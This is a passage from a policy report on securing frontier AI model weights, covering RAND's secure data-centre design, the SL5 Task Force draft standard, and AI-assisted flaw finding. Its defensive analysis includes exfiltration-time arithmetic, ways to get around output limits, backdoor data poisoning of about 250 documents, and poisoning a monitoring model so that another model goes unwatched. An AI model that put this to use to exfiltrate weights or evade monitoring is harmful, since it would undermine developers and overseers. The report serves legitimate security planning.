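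He agreed with the doomers on several points. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could adopt a measure that halved the speed of its research without falling behind. Requiring clearances for everyone would exclude foreign researchers the companies depend on. He also expected that protecting most algorithmic insights would cost too much.

He thought weights would be easier to protect, because the file is too large to move quickly and very few people need to touch it. Customers can use a model through an interface, and sometimes even retrain it slightly, without receiving the file. Certificate authorities show that an organisation can keep a secret worth billions of dollars while the whole world relies on it every day. In Brundage's sketch of success, several people must approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, equipment at both ends of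 each cable passes only approved kinds of query and response, and guards watch anyone who goes near the chips.

Brundage's goal was to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. This standard is useful because it limits how much security the defender needs. RAND's OC5 attacker can spend up to $1 billion on an operation, so for a model that costs $1 billion to make, Brundage's standard is at least as demanding as SL5. For a model that costs $100 million, SL4 might be enough. But a state that can't buy enough advanced chips can't recreate the model at any price, so it would have reason to spend more on theft.

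Brundage gave no date for any of this. He wrote that what companies were doing in 2025 would not stop capable states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. He supports the three-year view's claim that the problem can be solved, but takes no position on whether companies will solve it in time.

### Where weights differ from keys

Weights are safer than keys in one respect, their size, and harder to protect in several others.

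| | Internet naming system's root key | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few kilobytes at most | Terabytes |
| How often it is in use | About four ceremonies a year | Continuously |
| Where it is readable | Inside one small device | In the memory of many chips at once |
| Software that handles it | Small and rarely changed | Large and often changed |
| Normal time between replacements | Years | Months |

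A certificate authority can lock up its root key because it uses subordinate keys for daily work. Model weights have no such substitute, because chips must read all or much of them, unencrypted, to produce each word. A company with many customers also runs copies of the same model on thousands of chips, often in several data centres.

A model's large file size helps protect it from theft only where data leaves the data centre, and only if the intruder doesn't control the equipment there. In Nvidia's Rubin system, the links between the 72 chips in a rack carry 260 terabytes per second, according to VentureBeat, so a 2-terabyte model could cross them in about 8 milliseconds. Over an outside connection of one gigabit per second, the same file would take almost four and a half hours, and longer if the company limits the outgoing rate.

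Confidential computing is an attempt to make AI chips behave more like hardware security modules, with the weights readable only inside a protected area of the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for running models this way relies on isolating the processor and memory and on cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that the owner of a model can check this evidence remotely before sending the weights.

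Brundage thought that the features available in 2025 could not handle full-sized models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. Nvidia has since extended encryption to a whole rack with Rubin, which addresses the size problem. Only years of determined attacks can show whether the features withstand serious attackers, and the Ledger researchers found flaws in a much simpler device.

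An intruder who controls the approved route to a model can query it without ever seeing the weights, just as the DigiNotar intruder obtained signatures without the keys. With enough of the model's answers, the intruder could train an imitation. This would do less damage than theft of the weights, but a hardware barrier would not prevent it.

Companies have also been less careful with weights than certificate authorities are with root keys. Thiergart said developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected them to confine weights to data centres in future. A company can correct this much faster than it can build new chips, and until it does, no barrier around a data centre will protect the weights.

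### RAND's design for a secure inference data centre

RAND applied the same reasoning to a whole building in August 2026. Its secure inference data centre would run finished models for users (inference) but not train them. RAND describes it as an SL5 facility that protects the weights, the algorithms and the users' data from theft and tampering.

Engineers first divide the data centre into separate zones and give each one only the functions it needs, so that an intruder who takes over one zone doesn't automatically control the next. seL4 separated programs in this way on the helicopter's mission computer. A data centre can also use separate machines and wiring for each zone, so its operators don't have to trust one processor to keep the zones apart.

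Data diodes connect the zones. These are typically optical links with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Since the receiving side has nothing to transmit with, no software flaw can make data flow backwards. But users need to send questions in and get answers out, so an inference centre needs at least one path in each direction. A diode on the outbound path guarantees that nobody can send commands in through it, but it doesn't check whether the outgoing data are an answer or a piece of the model.

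That check belongs in the protocols, the rules for messages that pass between zones. RAND wants formal proofs for them. A proof might show that the inner zone accepts only messages in a fixed format, and that no sequence of messages can make it release anything other than an answer. HACMS provides some support for this approach. DARPA found that parsers, the routines that interpret incoming data, are responsible for a significant share of successful attacks, so its researchers verified them. However, a verified parser can't detect data hidden in an answer that looks like ordinary text, so the centre would still have to limit how much text leaves.

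RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". The designers start with the purpose of the data centre, remove every feature it doesn't need and carry the remaining requirements down to the level of circuits, rather than buying ordinary servers and adding security products to them. They use formal methods for the most critical components.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) began with the losses they wanted to prevent and worked back to five decisions. Comer works at RAND, and he and Young presented their method a little over four months before RAND published its design. The table pairs each decision with its likely effects.

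| Decision | What the attacker loses | What the users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delays | A permanent live connection to probe | Immediate answers at any time |
| Fixed software and no networking | Updates and network services as ways in | New features and quick repairs |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Flaws already known from common products | Cheap standard equipment |
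| Restricted physical inputs | Chances to smuggle in a device | Fast replacement of chips and models |
| Very few people on site | Staff to bribe or threaten | Repairs by hand at short notice |

Each decision removes whole routes to the weights. Fixed software also reduces the work of verification, because nobody has to keep repairing the proofs. But any flaw in the parts without a proof stays there until the next approved rebuild, and a state that finds it can exploit it until then.

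### How far the proven parts support the whole

The data centre differs from the helicopter mainly in where the untrusted software sits. On the Little Bird, engineers shut the untrusted camera program in a partition and kept the flight controls outside it. In an inference centre, the complicated software that runs the model has to read the weights, so the weights share a zone with the least trustworthy code. Even perfect partitions could only stop an intruder in that code from getting the weights out, not from reaching them. The HACMS results are therefore encouraging about the partitions between zones, but they don't show that anyone can secure a zone containing thousands of AI chips.

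RAND's claim that organisations can build such centres today "using proven technologies" is plausible for the individual parts, since militaries and power companies have used data diodes for years and seL4 has a long record. The claim is compatible with RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not yet possible, because that statement described protecting weights across an entire AI company. The new design makes SL5 look achievable largely by reducing what the system has to do, since it covers one building with severe limits on its use.

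A data centre built from proven parts would still need to be tested as a whole. RAND's summary gives neither a cost nor a construction time, and it recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the project is at an earlier stage than "today" suggests. HACMS gives a rough idea of the timing. If work began in August 2026 and a prototype took 16 months, as the first rebuilt quadcopter did, attackers could start testing it around the end of 2027. If the full programme took as long as HACMS did, it would finish in early 2031. A data centre is far larger than a helicopter, but its designers can use tools that the HACMS researchers had to invent.

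RAND acknowledges that the operating limits make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency might accept slow answers from a model that changes once a year, but a company that sells instant answers to millions of people and releases a new model every few months could not move its main business into such a centre.

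The centre also protects only the copies inside it. If the company offers the same model to the public from an ordinary data centre, a thief can steal it there. An intruder at the training site could copy the weights before they reach the secure building, or plant a backdoor that arrives with them. For now, the design suits a model that only a few users need, and only if its developer can protect the training site.

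## The plan to make SL5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029

RAND's inference centre would hold a finished model for a few users. The SL5 Task Force has the harder aim of enabling AI companies to train and study their most advanced models at SL5 without falling behind their competitors. Its draft standard is the most detailed public version of the view that AI companies can be secured within three years. Much of the standard concerns buildings, chips and staff, which take years to prepare however good the software is.

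### What the Task Force promises

The Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Thiergart led it with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner. By March 2026, its technical group had grown to 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. According to Thiergart's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, her team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

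The Task Force wants these companies to have the option of SL5 by "2028/2029". In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of three years, which would end in May 2028. The newer wording allows up to 19 months more.

The Task Force also wants a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. The buildings, chips and vetted staff have to be in place before the decision, so the six months are only for moving models and researchers onto the protected network.

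A company that waits until tests show that a model needs SL5 will leave that model exposed for up to six months. To protect it from the start, managers have to decide to use SL5 about six months before the model exists, when they can only guess what it will be able to do. IST expects that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, the stage the Task Force most wants to protect.

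### What the draft standard contains

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026, and the Task Force updated the online edition in June. It is an overlay, a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses, so a company that follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add.

The draft, version 0.1, has 43 controls in 10 families. Ten of the controls mostly require companies to apply existing government guidance on suppliers. A company that met all 43 would not be at SL5, because this version covers only measures that need years of preparation. Later versions will draw the rest from the rules for classified military systems.

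Thiergart and colleagues sort the work into five streams.

| Stream | Main requirements | A question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A network cut off from the internet, with a strict limit on data leaving the zones that hold weights | Can encrypted long-distance links keep out a state? |
| Physical | Shielded rooms without windows, and two people present at all times | Can a company certify its own buildings? |
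| Machine | AI chips that protect their own memory and run only approved code | Will such chips be available in time? |
| Personnel | Five levels of vetting and monitoring | Is private vetting good enough? |
| Supply chain | Inspected hardware and screened training data | Can anyone reliably detect poisoned data? |

The isolated network is for developing, training and using models inside the company, and nothing on it may be open to the public. The draft therefore largely avoids the question Thiergart raised in 2025, whether a company could keep serving customers at SL5. A company could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres, but it would have to keep its best model for itself. Thiergart and colleagues think companies might accept this, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to a company if used internally than if sold. Much of the plan's appeal to companies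 depends on this forecast.

Within the isolated network, the systems that work directly on the weights, including those that train and run models, sit in smaller zones called weight enclaves. Each enclave must fit inside one facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can work more freely on the rest of the isolated network, where AI models may also write and run experiments in confined environments.

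### How a limit on outgoing data protects the weights

A device at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. It does this in hardware, so an intruder who controls the enclave's software can't raise the limit. If a model takes up S bytes and the limit is B bits per second, copying it out takes at least

t = 8S / B seconds.

A 2-terabyte model is 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. In the last column of the table, a token is assumed to take up about 32 bits of plain text.

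| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 3,100 tokens per second |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 310 tokens per second |

At 100 kilobits per second, a thief would need about five years to steal the model, and the company would have replaced it long before then. The link could still carry about 270 million tokens a day, which is a lot of text for a research staff to read. The company can save capacity by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the final answers.

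The method works only if the model is much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A public service does not meet this condition. If a million customers each receive 50 tokens a second, their answers need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief with a link of that speed could take the whole model in less than three hours.

The limit also has to account for thieves who compress the weights or split the theft across enclaves. Storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cuts the five years to about 15 months. A thief who also controlled ten enclaves holding the same model could take a different tenth from each, which would cut the time to about 46 days. The thief would first have to get unapproved code to run in the enclaves, but a company should still base its limit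 on the size of the compressed file and apply it to all of its enclaves combined. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure and list the right threshold as an open question.

Staff could also get around the limit, because they carry data on encrypted drives when a company needs to move more than the link allows, such as a new model going to a second site. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and two disloyal employees who controlled a drive and its key could steal the data on it however slow the network was. The CIA lost its hacking tools from a network without effective controls on removable media, so these drives would need at least as much protection as the link.

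### Why the limit does not protect insights

An algorithmic insight can be short enough to pass through any useful link almost instantly. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which takes about a quarter of a second at 100 kilobits per second. A megabyte of source code takes 80 seconds. To make that page take a year to send, the company would have to limit the link to one bit every 22 minutes, and the model could then hardly answer anyone.

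Most insights would be outside the enclaves, on the wider network and in researchers' heads. The isolated network, guarded rooms and staff vetting protect them. The draft lists research and software among the assets to protect, but it lets a company choose lighter building rules if it is mainly worried about the theft of weights and encryption keys. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had followed the standard even if only one had seriously tried to protect its methods.

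### Buildings

The rooms have to follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The racks that process protected weights need their own shields to contain the faint signals that computers give off. The specification calls for a reduction of 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out.

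Governments routinely shield rooms, but probably not on the scale of an AI data centre. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reported an estimate of 751 megawatts for the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and 30 to 250 kilowatts for a rack of AI chips. If all the power went to racks, a site of that size would need 3,000 to 25,000 shielded racks. Every power cable and cooling pipe would have to pass through the shielding without letting signals out. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether weaker shielding would be enough.

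Construction times vary widely. Builders started on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in mid-2024, and part of it was running about 15 months later. The National Security Agency (NSA) broke ground on its data centre in Utah in January 2011 and finished it around May 2014, after repeated electrical failures. The Utah centre was designed for about 65 megawatts, less than a tenth of the estimate for the Indiana site.

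Adding security later is slower and more expensive than building it in, as the AI policy think tank IAPS pointed out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* after consulting 21 specialists. In an extreme case, the United States stopped building its Moscow embassy in 1985 because Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure, and staff did not move into the rebuilt embassy until 2000. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of AI data centres could become "stranded assets" that nobody can bring up to the necessary level of security. He also reported that many components were on back order for several years. A company that wants a secure site in 2028 therefore needs to change the plans for buildings that are under construction now.

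### Chips

An AI chip normally sits in a server whose main processor sends it work. If an intruder takes over that processor, the chip should still keep the weights secret. The draft therefore calls for chips that control access to their own memory, keep their own keys, encrypt the data that passes between them and check the signature on every program. The chips should also resist someone who physically opens them.

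Current chips have some of these features. Nvidia's Rubin system meets one item on the list by encrypting the links across a rack. But Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's older Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor can undermine the chip's security. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

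No current chip prevents what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an intruder strings together approved operations to do something nobody approved. One program may be allowed to copy a block of memory, and another to send a result out of the enclave. An intruder who can run them in the wrong order can send out a piece of the model. In 2024, researchers used Huawei's Ascend chips to demonstrate a possible defence, in which the chip itself checks that operations follow an approved sequence. A company could instead combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that they can't leak data in any combination. This needs no help from the chipmaker, but it makes the software harder to write.

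A chipmaker has to build security features into a chip before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory. A new flagship AI chip commonly takes three or four years from first architecture to volume production. Simpler chips can take less time. Google designed and installed its first AI chip in 15 months, though that chip only ran models that were already trained. Software can add to the delay. Nvidia announced confidential computing for its H100 chip in March 2022 and released the feature for general use about two years later.

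If chipmakers started on the missing features when the Task Force was founded, the first suitable flagship chips could arrive between March 2028 and March 2029. If they start now, late 2029 is the earliest likely date. Chipmakers sit on the Task Force's executive group, so some may have started, but none has announced a chip with all the missing features. AI companies can't easily force them to make one, because so few companies make this hardware that buyers have little leverage, as the American think tank FAI noted in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Google, which designs its own chips, is in a better position than a company that buys from Nvidia.

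Guards and locked rooms can make up for chips that don't resist physical attack, because nobody is allowed to be alone with the machines, but they don't protect against an intruder in the server's main processor. A company that activated SL5 in 2028 with ordinary chips would rely on the limit on outgoing data to contain that intruder.

### Vetted staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. At every level, employees fill in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employees and their references. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months and closely monitors people in the most sensitive jobs.

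Getting people through these checks should take less time than the buildings or the chips. The US government took about eight months to process a typical top-secret clearance in 2024 and 2025, and well over a year during a backlog around 2018. If the checks took eight months, a company that started in January 2027 could have its first staff ready that year. The government's process is therefore fast enough for a building that opens in 2029. Thiergart has called it too slow for the industry, which is true when a company wants to hire a researcher next month.

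Private checks are less certain to be good enough. A company can't search intelligence files or compel a foreign bank to reveal who is paying an employee. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers companies two routes, a formal partnership with the government or the private system of five levels. It rates the partnership as stronger, but the partnership may need new laws. It also calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research".

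Many researchers at AI companies are not American citizens. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a proposal to vet them instead of excluding them. Companies in other industries already use written plans to limit foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology, and AI companies could adapt these. Such a plan helps a company comply with export controls, but it can't reveal whether a foreign government is pressuring an employee's family.

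Many more people may also need the top level of vetting than it seems. The draft reserves that level for people who look after the weights, but also requires it of anyone who enters a protected room without an escort, and every place where people use the isolated network must be in such a room. A company with 1,000 researchers on the network would have to vet nearly all of them at the top level or provide hundreds of escorts. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes nine full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. A later version will probably need to relax one of these rules.

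### How the lead times compare with 2028 and 2029

The following dates assume that a company starts in January 2027 and works at the pace of the precedents.

| Task | Precedent | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Top-secret vetting | About 8 months | September 2027 |
| Data centre at commercial speed | First part of Abilene, about 15 months | April 2028 |
| Data centre at government speed | NSA in Utah, about 40 months | May 2030 |
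| Simple custom AI chip | Google's first, 15 months | April 2028 |
| New flagship AI chip | 3 to 4 years | January 2030 to January 2031 |

The tasks can run in parallel, so the completion date depends on the slowest one. A protected site is possible in 2028 or 2029 with existing chips and construction at commercial speed. With chips that meet every requirement on the list, it is likely by then only if chipmakers began well before 2027. The precedents are imperfect guides because Abilene did not require this kind of shielding and the NSA, unlike an AI company, had decades of experience with secure buildings.

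### Poisoned data and distant sites

An isolated network still has to take in training data, and some of that data may be hostile. An attacker can plant documents on public websites that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Help Net Security described research which found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows. In one such experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed about 250 documents to create a backdoor. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, so planting a useful backdoor in a frontier model may be harder.

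The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and people then review what the software flags. Suppose a training set has a billion documents and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewers would have to read a million innocent documents, which would take about eight person-years at a minute each. A rich company could afford that. The poisoned documents the software misses are a bigger problem. If it catches 90% of them, an attacker can get 250 through by planting 2,500, which is little harder than planting 250. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker and that a solution needs research breakthroughs, which can't be scheduled.

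The second difficulty is the distance between engineers and data centres. Thiergart observed in 2025 that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert, where land and power for large data centres are easier to find. The draft allows protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, joined to the data centres by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The authors are still unsure whether several such devices would keep out a state. The links also weaken the air gap, since an attacker who defeats the encryption has a path into the network.

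Training one model across several sites would be harder still. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, and at a limit of 1 megabit per second, a single 2-terabyte update would take half a year. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that couriers could carry the updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. Current methods exchange updates far more often, so companies would need new methods or would have to train each model at one site. Using one site is simpler, but it would have to meet SL5 and be large enough for the biggest training runs.

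### Nevo's path from pilot sites to full-scale centres

Nevo proposed that the government pay for much of this and build it in stages. The first stage would be a feasibility study of existing government and commercial sites. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. Engineers could test equipment there, and the government could run its own sensitive models. If a model trained elsewhere turned out to be dangerous or strategically important, it could be moved to a pilot site for emergency protection.

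Full-scale centres would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help to run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The cost is large for a security programme but modest compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that IAPS expected the industry to invest.

Nevo also wanted the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Their attacks could resemble a real top-priority operation much more closely than the tests on DARPA's helicopter did. Four exercises a year could show that a defence doesn't work, but they would be too few to prove that it is reliable.

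The stages make the two-to-three-year sprint look optimistic. If the sprint started in January 2027, the pilots took one year and full-scale construction took 15 to 40 months, the large centres would open between April 2029 and May 2031. The hardware research also has a modest target. Nevo asked for at least level 5 on the nine-level scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. At level 5, a component has worked in realistic tests, but nobody has yet made it into a product. Pilot sites within three years therefore seem much more likely than full-scale centres with new hardware.

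### Slower research and slow-changing habits

Strict security slows research. People wait for approvals, share results with fewer colleagues and can't try a new tool on the day it appears. Those who study the models themselves are slowed the most. Interpretability researchers, who examine how a model arrives at its answers, need direct access to the weights and so would have to work through an enclave. A researcher who now tries ten small changes in a day would need two weeks for the same work if each change took a day to test and sign. Much research on AI safety depends on this kind of trial and error with the strongest available model, so strict security could delay it.

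Habits may take longer to change than equipment. AI researchers are used to discussing their work freely inside the company, and sometimes outside it. They also use a lot of software written by strangers. A company can write its own replacements, but flaws in new tools with few users tend to last longer because fewer people run into them. Writing the replacements also requires more programmers, whom a foreign service might recruit.

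Nevo answers that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of an empty building or an unused chip feature, but less true of preparing staff to work under SL5 rules. Google needed about six years to move half of its devices to a new network without disrupting work, and the Task Force allows six months for a bigger change. A company that had never practised would discover all its incompatible tools at once, probably while racing a competitor. It could rehearse by moving one research team at a time, or by working under SL5 rules for two weeks each year. Rehearsing would take some research time, but far less than permanent isolation would, and it would show whether the company could actually make the switch.

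### Sabotage may be easier than theft

The limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a saboteur, who may need to get only a few hundred poisoned documents into the training data. Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another for dangerous behaviour, so a saboteur could poison the monitoring model's training data instead of the main model's, which could leave the main model unmonitored.

Sabotage can also be physical. Harris and his co-author claimed that an attack costing $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The public version of their report omits the details, so outsiders can't check the claim. It is clearer that data centres make good targets. According to Help Net Security, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Keeping all the weights in one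 building makes them easier to guard but also makes the building a more attractive target. A company can reduce the damage by keeping encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere, but it can't quickly replace the chips.

Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect the integrity and availability of models, but their measures against theft are much more developed than those against poisoned data. States may prefer theft most of the time, because it gives them a model they can use, while sabotage only harms a rival. Thiergart expects that preference to weaken as AI starts to speed up AI research. By 2028 or 2029, a company could therefore be well protected against the theft of its weights but still lack a dependable defence against sabotage.

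### Whether companies would switch it on

Companies may refuse to isolate themselves for fear of falling behind. RAND has pointed to competitive pressure as a problem for companies' voluntary security commitments. The practitioner jbash expected clients to choose something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft would partly allow this, because it lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings and lets the company decide which models are advanced enough to need protection.

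There is some evidence that AI companies are interested. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director, with a disclaimer that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the document. Helping to write a standard costs a company very little, so ordering different chips or redesigning a building would be a much stronger sign of interest. Nevo left open whether the government should require companies to use the new tools or pay them to do so. A rule that applied to every frontier company would remove the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, but not foreign ones.

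A company would benefit from doing part of the work even if it never reached SL5. Only a few states can mount a top-priority operation, but many more governments and criminal groups can defeat ordinary corporate security. Each improvement leaves fewer of them able to steal a model. A leading state that stole a model would have reasons to keep it from terrorists and rivals, but the model could still leak to the public, as the NSA's hacking tools eventually did.

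Some parts of the plan are also available sooner than others. A company does not need to wait for a new chip or building to limit outgoing data, require two people to approve every transfer of weights, and allow only signed code to run on machines that hold the weights. These measures would not stop a state that had recruited the right two employees, but they would make it much harder to steal a model through the network alone.

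## Whether AI that finds and repairs flaws shortens the timetable

The SL5 plan puts barriers around software that its designers expect to contain flaws. If AI could find and repair most of those flaws within a few years, the barriers would have fewer attacks to stop, and the past fifty years would be a poor guide to the next three. For example, the estimate that half of the Linux kernel's flaws would remain after three years assumes that developers keep working at their historical pace.

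To remove a flaw, someone has to find it, write a repair, check that the flaw is real and the repair works, and install the repair on every machine that runs the software. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others, so software doesn't become secure ten times sooner just because AI finds flaws ten times faster.

### Finding flaws

AI models have become much better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no guidance.

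Two months later, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain critical software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, compared with an average of about 180 a year among the Firefox flaws that Shi and colleagues collected.

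CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. That survey figure is hard to interpret. It rests on 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher because many partners are missing from the survey. But the total may mix dangerous flaws with trivial ones, since only about a quarter have a high or critical rating so far.

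Many of the flaws are in the kind of software AI companies depend on. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard lists flaws in the Linux kernel, the OpenSSL encryption library and Firecracker, which keeps virtual machines apart on a shared server. Most of the published entries are memory errors, a class of flaw that specialists first described in 1972.

### Writing repairs

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition, tested whether AI systems could repair flaws as well as find them. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that worked without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code written in C and Java. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the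 figures were 37% and 25%. In the final, the systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. All 11 patches were for Java programs, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and none were for the six unplanted flaws in C. This is discouraging for an AI company because operating systems and chip drivers are mostly written in C. But six is a small sample, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

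DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. A task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired and the 11 patches they wrote for real ones. A single team would probably have spent less, because seven teams were competing over the same flaws. Either way, the cost is too small to hold back a company that spends billions on computing.

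The competition made answers unusually easy to check, because the organisers knew where they had put the flaws. After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to try their systems on important software in everyday use. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. With such software, someone has to convince the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, that a flaw is real and that the patch won't break anything.

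### Checking what the AI reports

Most of the delay now comes from checking possible flaws. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each one and judge how serious it is before anyone reports it, though it has also sent many unreviewed findings straight to maintainers. By November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and people had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the dashboard's counts from May, which allows a comparison with November.

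| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share was low in May partly because many maintainers had only just received their reports. That explanation was weaker by November, since Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

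People disagree about how many of the reports are useful. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It looked at 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to judge the other nine.

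Another test went much better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's new scanner. They accepted 85, found that 11 duplicated known problems and rejected only one. The two results may differ because outside testers can confirm that a program misbehaves, but its maintainers know better whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code.

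The number of repairs is also uncertain. VulnCheck counted 217 in the public ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard, about a third of the 629 shown on the dashboard. The reason for the gap is unclear. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, neither count includes it. The broadest figure, in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, is just over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws, or about 7%. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

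Anthropic's scanner, launched that month, sends its findings to maintainers without human review, so the maintainers have to check them. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with serious reports. It will therefore do the least for understaffed projects, even though they have the greatest need. But good reports can make checking quicker. Help Net Security quoted Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that an engineer can verify a report right away if it includes a working demonstration of the flaw.

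### The repair queue

A simple calculation shows why faster finding does so little by itself. Suppose a company's software contains 10,000 flaws. AI finds 1,000 a month and engineers repair 300 a month. After ten months, the AI has found them all, the engineers have repaired 3,000, and 7,000 are still open. The engineers close the last one after about 33 months. In general, if there are N flaws, and people or machines find f a month and repair r a month, with r smaller than f, then

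flaws open when the search ends = N × (1 − r/f)

months until the last repair = N / r.

The second formula doesn't contain f, so once finding is faster than repairing, finding flaws faster still doesn't bring the end any closer.

| Found per month | Repaired per month | Open when the search ends | Last repair | Average wait for a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 7,000 | 33 months | 12 months |
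| 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 | 33 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 17 months | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | None | 10 months | None |

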